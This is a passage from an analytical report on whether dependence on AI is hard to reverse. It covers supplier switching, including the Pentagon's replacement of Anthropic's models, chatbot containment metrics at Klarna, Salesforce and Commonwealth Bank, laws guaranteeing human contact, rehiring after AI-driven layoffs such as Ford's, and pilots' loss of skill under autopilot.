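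The Act would help the insurer most with the $40,000 for stored data and memory. It doesn't entitle customers to a provider's trade secrets, so the insurer couldn't take the model to a new supplier, and it doesn't rule out penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. The insurer would still have to rewrite its prompts, retrain its staff and approve the supplier, which together cost $160,000 in the example.

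### Retired models and changed terms

Suppliers regularly retire old models, and a firm that stays with the same supplier must still test its prompts on the replacement. This can make the firm more likely to switch suppliers, because it has to pay for some of the work either way. If a retirement forced the insurer to spend $60,000 on new prompts and tests anyway, the extra cost of moving to the rival would fall from $280,000 to $220,000, and the insurer would switch.

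When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Businesses that had connected their own software to GPT-4o never lost access, so the complaints came from people using ChatGPT. They had no software connections to rebuild, but they were used to the old model, and some were fond of it.

Uncertainty about future terms may also drive customers away. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) argued that OpenAI was winning users because people were unsure whether Anthropic would keep its Fable 5 model in its subscription plans. OpenAI had just temporarily lifted a usage limit for its own subscribers. This was one observer's impression, and he gave no count of how many people switched.

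A month earlier, customers had lost Fable 5 completely. The US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted by Willison, that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that access began to return on 1 July. Anthropic's other models had stayed available, and few firms could have come to depend on Fable 5 because it was only days old when it was disabled.

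The order still alarmed governments abroad. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes European and Canadian leaders' fears that US rules could suddenly cut off their projects. A Canadian firm with contracts with three American AI companies would be protected if one of them raised its prices, but not if the US government restricted all three.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

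The largest known forced change of supplier began in February 2026. Claude had been the first leading AI model on the US military's classified networks, where it was used partly through Maven, the contractor Palantir's system for analysing intelligence. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

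On 27 February President Trump told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave it six months to phase them out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which made the deadline 2 September.

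Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported. Installing the new models took much longer. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

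On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The replacement therefore took about seven months from the removal order.

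Officials described the move as painless. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Neither man is neutral, since Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven to the military. The Pentagon could also order its staff to move almost regardless of expense or disruption, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary firm would find moving worthwhile.

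An anonymous official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed this on the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which lacked agents and access to email, so the complaint was more about how the military had set up its AI than about whose model it used.

The legal dispute was still open in late November 2026. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). In a separate challenge, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain decision by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case on 13 October, and 17 former national security officials supported the request,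 according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't oblige it to return to Claude. If it did return, it would face the costs of switching a second time. The rest of the government had not fully broken with Anthropic, since Lin found that officials were still discussing sensitive work with its Mythos model.

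Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on one model, and his remedy was to buy several. All the replacements he and his colleagues named were other language models. Losing one of several suppliers will do less damage, which also weakens the case for keeping analysts in practice at working without AI. Another official at the same September conference, asked about the new models, described a rule that staff could not bring a piece of work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

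## Removal of human contact in customer service

Employees usually notice when AI makes their work worse, and they can tell a manager. Customers also notice when it makes service worse, but if they can only reach a chatbot, the company may never hear about it. The company may even take the lack of complaints as a sign that the chatbot works, and cut the staff who would have heard them.

### How failures can look like success

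Suppose a phone company receives 10,000 customer contacts a month and has a chatbot answer all of them first. The chatbot solves 6,000 problems. Another 2,500 customers ask for a person, who solves their problem, and 1,500 give up. The company then hides the option to speak to a person behind several more questions, and another 1,000 customers give up before they find it.

| | Short route to a person | Long route to a person |
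|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Person solves the problem | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Customer gives up | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Contacts closed without a person | 75% | 85% |
| Problems solved | 85% | 75% |

The *containment rate* is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent. It rises by ten points here, although the chatbot is no better and the company solves fewer problems. If half of the 2,500 people who gave up try once more and give up again, containment rises further, to about 87%, because each failed attempt counts as another contained contact.

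If each employee handles 250 contacts a month, the company now seems to need six people instead of ten. Once it has cut the other four, any rise in requests creates a queue. More customers then settle for the chatbot or give up, so the next month's figures seem to justify another cut. None of this requires better AI, so the loop could pass the second test for a ratchet.

Customers who type slowly, write in a second language or have an unusual problem are probably more likely to give up. If the company surveys only customers who finish a conversation, it won't hear from those who gave up.

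A chatbot can also close a contact by giving a wrong answer that the customer believes. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy didn't allow this. The conversation would have counted as a success in a containment rate at the time. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt.

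Contacts with human agents also fall when a chatbot solves more problems, which benefits customers. To tell whether this is the reason, a company has to check whether customers had their problems solved and whether they came back.

### Salesforce's missing 14%

Salesforce, which sells business software, reported in early 2025 that the AI agent on its help site had handled 380,000 customer interactions and resolved 84% of them, and that only 2% had needed a person. The agent neither resolved nor passed on the other 14%, or about 53,000 interactions. Some of those customers may have found the answer elsewhere or lost interest. A manager who looked only at the containment rate, the share of interactions not passed to a person, would have seen 98% and missed these unresolved cases.

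Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a podcast interview later that year that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said AI was handling about half of customer conversations, with satisfaction scores similar to those for human agents. The company said it had moved hundreds of the affected staff into other jobs. Salesforce sells the same AI agents to other firms, so it has a strong reason to present the cuts as a success. Its customers are businesses, many with large contracts, and they can probably reach a person more easily than someone disputing a phone bill can.

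### Klarna from 2024 to 2026

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the most famous case of a firm that replaced support staff with AI and then reversed the decision, though the reversal was smaller than many headlines suggested.

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI and launched a month earlier, had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents, according to ITPro's *Klarna’s AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people*. Fortune (2024) reported that in August the company's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, spoke of eventually shrinking the workforce to about 2,000.

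Klarna's falling headcount is only loosely connected to the number of support jobs AI replaced, though people often cite it as a measure of them. Klarna outsources customer service work, so many of the people whose work the assistant took over would have been on another company's payroll. Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 in December 2022 to 3,422 two years later. Finextra attributes an earlier part of the fall to Klarna not replacing people who left, while Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports layoffs.

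In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg News that Klarna had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...* (Bussewitz, 2026). He said customers should always be able to speak to a person, and Klarna began recruiting for what he called an "Uber type" customer service workforce.

Within days, Klarna's CEO denied that this was a retreat. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, reports him explaining that the new recruits would handle complex conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced, while the assistant would also take on more work. For example, it could now tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it couldn't do at launch.

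In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said Klarna's assistant was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people, and by November Klarna put the equivalent at 853 people. These equivalents are hard to interpret, because the launch figures imply about 3,300 conversations a month for each agent replaced, while the May figures imply only about 1,600. Either the later contacts took much longer, or Klarna had changed how it counted. The assistant's share of chats was still two-thirds, the same as in its first month. If reliance on the assistant had been reinforcing itself unchecked, that share should have grown.

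Klarna also reported that its assistant settled a chat in two minutes on average, compared with 11 for human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers were equally satisfied with both. The fall in repeat enquiries is the most useful of these results, because customers whose problems remain unsolved tend to come back. The other two are not fair comparisons, because AI gets the simple questions and people get the difficult ones, as Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive. Human agents who satisfy customers equally well on harder problems may be doing a better job. Leggett also said that customers had complained of generic answers, and that Klarna had lost staff who knew the company well.

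Klarna said in November 2025 that the assistant had saved it $60 million. Its customer service and operations costs still rose from $46 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $51 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026). Currency movements explain most of the increase. The number of customers grew by 28% over the same year, so the cost per customer fell by about 14%.

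Klarna's headcount kept falling despite the renewed recruitment. At the end of 2025 it was 49% lower than in late 2022, which would leave about 2,800 employees, some 600 fewer than a year before. Klarna may not count people who work "Uber type" shifts as employees, so its headcount could leave out some of the people who answer customers.

Klarna's customers can reach a person again, but the AI assistant still comes first. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025*, the assistant works around the clock in more than 25 markets, and customers can ask for a human agent or a callback if it can't resolve their problem. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a second assistant, which handles shopping, returns and bookings through WhatsApp and iMessage (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026)). The second is a personal assistant rather than a support line, but it shows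 that Klarna is still moving more of its customer contact to AI.

Klarna went back to hiring people about 15 months after launching the assistant, apparently without much difficulty. This counts against a ratchet, because the first test is whether going back becomes slower or more expensive. It may have been easy because people still answered a third of Klarna's chats and the outsourcing industry had many trained agents. A company that went back after ten years, when most of its competitors had also automated, might find far fewer trained agents to hire.

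### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI "voice bot" that answered calls. The 45 were part of a wider cut of 90, according to *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff told their union that calls were rising (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*).

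Both claims could be true. If calls rose by 3,000 a week for other reasons and the bot handled 2,000, it would have helped, but staff would still have been busier than before. Even on the bank's own figure, the cut looks too large. Spread over 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 each, which would fill a 38-hour week only if calls averaged more than 50 minutes.

The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not share its call figures. The bank withdrew the cuts in August, before the next hearing. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers had been offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, and the bank admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank told Information Age that its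 assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised. The 45 workers could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

The staff on the phones could see what the bank's figure had left out, and a union and a tribunal gave them a way to make managers listen. A company with no phone staff left has no one in a position to notice such omissions. Many companies also have no union, and an outsourced agent in another country has little chance of challenging a client's decision.

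The victory was also small, since the 45 were less than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre staff. Larger cuts followed elsewhere. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports the union's count of more than 1,000 jobs cut in 2026, many of them in technology. The bank says over 500 of the people affected moved into other roles. In November a parliamentary committee called in the heads of Australia's four biggest banks, and its chair, Ed Husic, criticised them for moving work offshore and for how they use AI (AAP's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026)).

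### Britain's tax helpline

Unhappy Klarna customers can pay another way, and the risk of losing them is one of the main forces that might stop reliance on language models from reinforcing itself. Public services don't face this risk, since a taxpayer, for example, can't choose a different tax office.

HMRC, the British tax authority, spent years steering people from its phone lines to its website and a digital assistant. It cut phone staff because it expected online services to reduce calls, but calls fell less than expected. This began before language models were in wide use, but the logic was the same. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found in 2024 that callers had spent a combined 798 years on hold in 2022–23, more than twice as long as three years earlier. The office described some customers as caught in a downward spiral of service pressures and cuts.

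In 2023–24 HMRC's phone system cut off about 44,000 callers who had waited 70 minutes. They did not reach a person on those calls, but they may still have needed one. A parliamentary committee later accused HMRC of deliberately running a poor phone service to push people online, which HMRC denied.

In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline for half of every year. It dropped the plan the next day after an outcry from politicians, accountants and charities. Two months later the government gave it £51 million to improve its phone service. A public service can therefore restore human contact when enough people object, but in this case it took years of bad service and an unusually blunt announcement before they did. If the helpline had only become slightly slower every year, there might never have been such an outcry.

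### Resolution, staffing and forecasts

Few independent figures exist on whether customers get their problems solved. In a late 2023 survey of 5,728 customers, the research firm Gartner found that only 14% of service issues were fully resolved through self-service, which includes websites and phone menus as well as chatbots. For issues customers considered very simple, the figure was 36%. Current AI agents are much better than the tools those customers used, so today's figures are probably higher. Still, the survey shows that customers' accounts can differ widely from a company's containment rate.

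Companies can also use AI to help their agents while keeping customers in contact with a person. In a call-centre study cited by SIEPR, an AI assistant raised agents' overall productivity by 15%, and novices resolved 30% more issues per hour. The most skilled agents didn't get faster, and the quality of their responses fell slightly. Such a company may still need fewer agents, but a customer with an unusual problem starts with someone who can recognise it.

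New agents usually learn from simple questions, which a chatbot would take first. Employment of young customer service representatives in the United States has already fallen while that of older ones has not, though AI may be only part of the reason.

In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Gartner predicted that AI would automate one in ten agent interactions by 2026, up from 1.6%, and would save contact centres $80 billion in labour costs that year. The automation forecast looks too low for the companies in this section, with about half of conversations automated at Salesforce and two-thirds of chats at Klarna, but these companies are not typical. Nobody has a reliable worldwide figure to compare with the $80 billion.

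In March 2025 Gartner predicted that by 2027, half of the organisations that had expected to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans, but also that by 2029, AI would resolve 80% of common service issues without a person. Both could come true if customers' demands grow enough to absorb the time saved, as seems to have happened at Commonwealth Bank. Neither forecast is evidence about what has happened so far.

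### Laws that guarantee a person

Spain has gone furthest, with a customer service law passed in December 2025 that covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, telecoms and banking. They may not rely only on automated answering and must let customers speak to a person on request. On average, they must answer 95% of calls requesting a person within three minutes. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt, so there are no results yet.

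European Union rules are narrower. Since June 2026, member states have had to give people who buy financial services online a right to human help if the seller uses tools such as chatbots. This right applies before they sign a contract, and afterwards only in justified cases. The EU's data protection law also lets people ask for a human to review certain fully automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, but it doesn't help someone who can't get an answer about a bill.

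In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced a plan in August 2024 to let bank customers reach a person by pressing one button, but it had not adopted a rule when the administration changed five months later. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer callers to a person in the United States on request. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

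A right to ask for a person does little on its own to stop the loop. The phone company in the example already offers this option, and 1,000 of its customers give up before they find it. A limit on waiting times is much stronger. If the company had to answer nearly all 2,500 requests within three minutes, it would need roughly the ten people it started with, and it couldn't reduce demand by letting the queue grow. The law would still let it cut jobs when the chatbot solved more problems, which is a good reason to need fewer staff because fewer customers would then ask for a person.

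Such a law would also preserve some of the skill needed to go back, since the company would have to keep enough trained people to handle everyone who asks. But a time limit covers only how quickly someone answers. The company could meet it with a token channel, staffed by agents who read from the same script as the chatbot and cannot refund a charge or correct a mistake.

Regulators could send in test customers with problems they know the chatbot can't solve. The testers would record how long it took to reach a person and whether that person could fix the problem.

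## Rehiring after AI replaced staff

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both backed away fairly quickly from replacing staff with AI. If employers could usually do this, reliance on AI would be reversible, however fast it grew. But two famous cases aren't enough to tell how often employers go back, or whether they could still do so years later.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford is the best-known case of 2026, but many accounts of it are wrong. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, says the carmaker fired many of its engineers in favour of AI and rehired them when quality fell. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives much the same account. Hong (2026), in *AI rebounding*, wrongly dates all the hiring to June 2026, the month Ford's managers talked about it.

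Ford had added about 350 experienced engineers over three years. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to a Bloomberg report in SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Ford's statement, printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, refers to "internal promotions or new talent", so some of the 350 had never left. Neither account gives the number who came back.

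It is also unclear why the former employees had left. In *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (Moore, 2026), Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said many veterans had retired or moved on before their knowledge reached the company's AI systems. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality wrong* (2026) calls this explanation vague and notes that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. Ford may therefore have pushed some of them out to save money, which is different from dismissing them because AI could do their work.

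Language models seem to have played little part. Poon said Ford had wrongly expected good results from giving AI its existing design requirements, and another executive blamed "automated quality systems", but neither named the tools. The AI that Ford describes in most detail checks video and smartphone photos for wrong or badly fitted parts. Ford introduced those systems in January and December 2024, according to MENA TECH. By then it had apparently been adding veterans for months, so those systems can't be the reason for the first hires. Ford uses OpenAI and Anthropic models in vehicle design, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by a forum user, ryannix123, in *Ford Looks to Innovate Faster With AI Agents and Nvidia GPUs*. However, the quoted passage doesn't connect them with the quality problems.

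Ford responded by adding both people and AI. The veterans run compulsory weekly design reviews, teach younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The company also added more than 100,000 automated tests that use AI. In June 2026 it ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of faults in the first 90 days of ownership, up from tenth the year before. It still has more recalls than any other US carmaker, though it expects recalls to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones. The veterans may not account for all of the improvement in ranking, because Ford also reorganised its engineering and quality teams in 2023.

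Ford's case is therefore better evidence about tacit knowledge than about language models. Its written design requirements left out much of what its engineers knew, and it could repair the damage because people with that knowledge were still around and willing to work.

### Could one in five workers have been asked back?

SHL, which sells tests for staff and job applicants, published a much larger claim in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that the research firm Propeller Insights surveyed 2,036 employed adults online for SHL in June and July, about half in the United States and half in Britain. About 19% of the Americans and 13% of the British said their employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. In the headline of Hong's article, this becomes nearly 20% of the workers *whom AI replaced*, which would be far fewer people.

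SHL's rate of 19% can't be right for the whole workforce. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, equates 5.1% of US wage and salary jobs with 7.9 million, which implies about 155 million jobs. Nineteen per cent of that is roughly 30 million people. US employers cited AI for only about 176,000 announced job cuts over 2025 and the first ten months of 2026 (54,836 and 121,401 respectively), according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Hong reports.

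Challenger's count misses cuts that employers don't announce or don't blame on AI. But even if it included only one in a hundred AI-related cuts, and employers invited back every worker affected, fewer than 18 million people would have been invited back. At Challenger's rate, about one of SHL's 1,029 American respondents would have lost a job to AI, but about 197 said they had lost one to AI and been invited back.

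Businesses' own answers also make SHL's figure hard to believe. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14% of respondents in 2026 said that AI had reduced their organisation's workforce over the previous year. If those organisations were of average size, had replaced everyone they employed and had then asked them all back, that would still be only 14% of workers. (SHL's respondents may have been describing earlier years as well.)

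Some of these respondents had probably lost a few tasks or a freelance contract rather than a job. Others may have believed an employer who blamed AI for an ordinary cost cut. Careless answers can also inflate the count, especially when a survey asks about something rare. If one person in 1,000 had this experience and 5% of everyone else ticked the box by mistake, about 98% of the people who ticked it would be wrong. The survey's reported five-point margin of error doesn't cover such mistakes.

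SHL also has a commercial interest in the idea that employers misjudge their staff. Its survey asked about invitations to return, so it doesn't show how many people went back.

### What employers report

Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, surveyed employers instead. Hong reports that 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later restored the same or similar ones. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says that 3 in 10 employers cut jobs after adopting AI and then brought them back, which sounds like 3 in 10 of all employers. Both versions could be true only if more than nine in ten employers had cut jobs because of AI, and in McKinsey's survey only 14% had. Hong's version is probably right, since a Robert Half executive also used it in an interview with the television station WPXI. If 14% of employers cut jobs and 32% of those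 restored them, that is four or five employers in every hundred.

A manager who cut fifty jobs and restored one could say yes when asked about restoring jobs. Managers may also restore jobs for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. Among the US managers who had restored jobs, 40% said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI couldn't replace, but 39% said business had grown. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports a similar Canadian survey, in which 37% said teams hadn't fully or consistently adopted the AI tools and 33% said the remaining staff were overworked or burnt out. An employer that restored jobs because staff hadn't taken up the tools may cut the same jobs again once they do.

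In February 2026, Careerminds, which sells workforce-planning software, polled 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past year. Among organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, about 33% had already refilled between a quarter and half of those jobs, and about 36% had refilled more than half (Tilo, 2026). Together, these shares are more than double Robert Half's rate, although both companies asked about employers that had cut jobs for AI.

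More than half of Careerminds' respondents said they had rehired within six months. That figure may overstate how quickly employers rehire, because the survey covered only people who had made layoffs in the past year and so could hardly include an employer that rehired after three years.

CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* overstates another of the poll's results. Only 8.4% of respondents would do everything the same way again, but those who would change something don't necessarily regret the decision. According to Careerminds, 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved, while 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the jobs without operational trouble. Most of the others said AI had successfully replaced some of the jobs but not all.

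### Whether the same jobs come back

Payroll records are more reliable than these surveys, but the available ones don't show why people lost their jobs. Visier, a workforce-analytics company, has records of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). People Matters reports that about 5.3% of laid-off workers typically return to their former employer, and that the rate rose in 2025. Visier's head of research said it was hard to tell what caused the rise, according to Axios' *“Boomerang” hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025).

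If 5.3% of the workers in Challenger's count returned, that would be about 9,300 people. The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the people they laid off because of AI, which would be about 53,000 of the workers in Challenger's count.

None of these figures matches restored jobs to the ones employers cut, so we can't tell from them whether the new jobs have the same seniority, pay and location. Some signs suggest that they often differ. The Washington Times (2026) reported that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta had added undisclosed numbers of workers in redefined roles to help steer their AI. The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* cites the research firm Forrester for the claim that the jobs come back abroad or at much lower wages. However, TechSpot describes the move abroad as a prediction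 Forrester made in late 2025.

Junior jobs seem least likely to return. In Careerminds' poll, nearly a third of respondents said AI-related cuts had hit entry-level roles hardest, and 35% of the hiring managers in Robert Half's research were putting more emphasis on experienced staff than on beginners. A company that cut ten juniors and hired three experienced people could truthfully say it had restored similar jobs. Its work might return to normal, but it would still have lost ten positions in which people learned the job, and nobody would be training to succeed the three.

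### The price of coming back

Among the people in SHL's survey who said an employer had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 40% wanted to know how the employer would use AI in their job. Only 8% said they would refuse whatever the terms. These percentages come from roughly 330 people, many of whom had probably not had the experience they described. The percentages also don't measure what employers paid to rehire people.

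Gartner expects rehiring to cost employers more, while Forrester expects them to pay less. Each could be right about different workers. An engineer who knows why a part keeps failing can negotiate for higher pay, but a call-centre agent whose job could move abroad has little bargaining power.

Raising rehired workers' pay could make employers more likely to delegate their work to AI again. If a worker who used to cost $80,000 a year returns at $96,000, an AI system that does the same job for $90,000 becomes worth buying. This would pass the first two tests for a ratchet, because returning to human workers costs more and that cost encourages further delegation even if AI hasn't improved. A guarantee of job security has the opposite effect, since the employer must pay to break it. Bussewitz reports that Brooks Holtom, a management professor, advises returning workers to seek a renewable one-year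 contract with a payout if the employer ends it early. Such a contract would delay a second cut only briefly.

### Why going back gets harder

An employer that changes its mind after six months can call people who recently did the job. After ten years, many of them will have retired or settled into other careers. If an insurer lets 100 claims handlers go and 15% of those still available become unreachable each year, it could still reach enough of them to rehire 50 after four years, but not after five.

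| Years after the cut | Former staff still available | People needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 0 |
| 3 | 61 | 0 |
| 5 | 44 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 15 | 9 | 41 |

For the first four years, the insurer could fill every job with former staff, and a survey would show that rehiring was easy. The table's figures for later years are also too optimistic, because former staff who are still available may be out of practice. The insurer would have to hire everyone else from employers that kept people doing this work. Ford could recruit from its suppliers only because they still had experienced engineers.

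Language models have been in wide use for only about four years, so all the reversals so far have come early. Even hundreds of easy reversals in 2025 and 2026 would be weak evidence of how hard it will be to go back in 2036. Ford's veterans learned their trade over decades, and many will presumably retire before then. Ford's ability to recover from the same mistake again depends largely on how much the veterans teach the younger engineers.

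The surveys could also miss the difficulty of rehiring once it appears. The 68% of managers in Robert Half's survey who had not restored jobs may include some who are happy with AI and some who wanted people back but couldn't find them. Researchers could ask employers every year how long they took to fill each restored job and how much training the new person needed. If both kept rising for the same kind of job, returning to human staff would be getting harder.

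### Whether failures make other employers cautious

Public failures could prevent some cuts. A manager who reads about Ford might keep experienced staff, or at least have them write down what they know before they leave. In October 2025, after Klarna and Commonwealth Bank had changed course, only 20% of 321 customer service leaders told Gartner that they had reduced staff because of AI. But the others may have held back because the AI wasn't good enough, rather than because of failures at other companies.

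Other figures show little sign of caution among employers. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Even so, the share expecting cuts over the next year rose to 39% in 2026. In Challenger's count, the job cuts that employers blamed on AI rose from about 4,600 a month in 2025 to about 12,100 a month in 2026. The bad publicity may have slowed this increase, but it didn't stop it.

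This may be partly because employers publicize job cuts more than reversals. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that shareholders may welcome a cut, which makes it embarrassing to admit later that the company wasn't ready. Managers also have a reasonable argument for ignoring the failures they do hear about, because a chatbot that disappointed customers in 2024 is weak evidence of what a much better model can do in 2026.

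## Autopilot, satellite navigation and calculators as precedents

Pilots, drivers and schoolchildren were handing work to machines long before offices had language models, so we have had time to see what happened to the skills they stopped using every day. Airlines still pay pilots to practise flying by hand, and schools make children do sums that a calculator could do, but most drivers have stopped practising map-reading.

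### What airline pilots forget

An airliner's automation has layers that pilots can switch off separately. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot which control movements are needed, and the flight management computer works out the route and tracks the aircraft along it.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. All of them had practised flying without the cockpit's automated aids when they first trained, but only two said they still did so even occasionally.

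The pilots still flew well by hand. On the way into the airport, they strayed from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases without the autopilot and flight director and in 4 of 48 with full automation, but this difference could be due to chance. Pilots sometimes made more errors with partial automation than with none. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they made speed errors in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director on and 2 of 32 with it off.

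The mental skills needed for flying had held up much less well. When the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon instead of by computer, only one of the 16 avoided every serious error. Seven were in the wrong place when they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted height. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment, but they made mistakes in keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

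The researchers also made some instruments fail, after secretly disabling the alerts that report such faults. When the airspeed readings failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until they got a warning that the aircraft was about to stall (lose the lift that keeps it in the air). Half the pilots set off that warning at least four times. The seven who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airlines' regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar faults.

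Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. A 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues is better evidence of forgetting. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months, and then found that their hand-eye skills had lasted but their memory for procedures had not.

Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator also made more navigation errors. Watching the automation closely may help pilots keep their thinking skills, although pilots whose minds wander may also be worse at navigating to begin with. Inattention is also a likely explanation for the Polish doctors' results.

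### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, causing false readings for about a minute at most, and the autopilot had disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots were in charge. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and within a minute the aircraft was outside the limits of safe flight. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

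*Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, cites the crash as an example of skill eroding through reliance on automation. The French investigators' findings fit never-skilling better. The copilots' training met the regulations, but it had never covered flying by hand at high altitude or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

The stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computer rejected the data it needed for the warning, so the warning stopped. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Better hand-flying might have kept the aircraft out of the stall, but the investigators also blamed the design of the warnings, poor teamwork and the shock of the failure.

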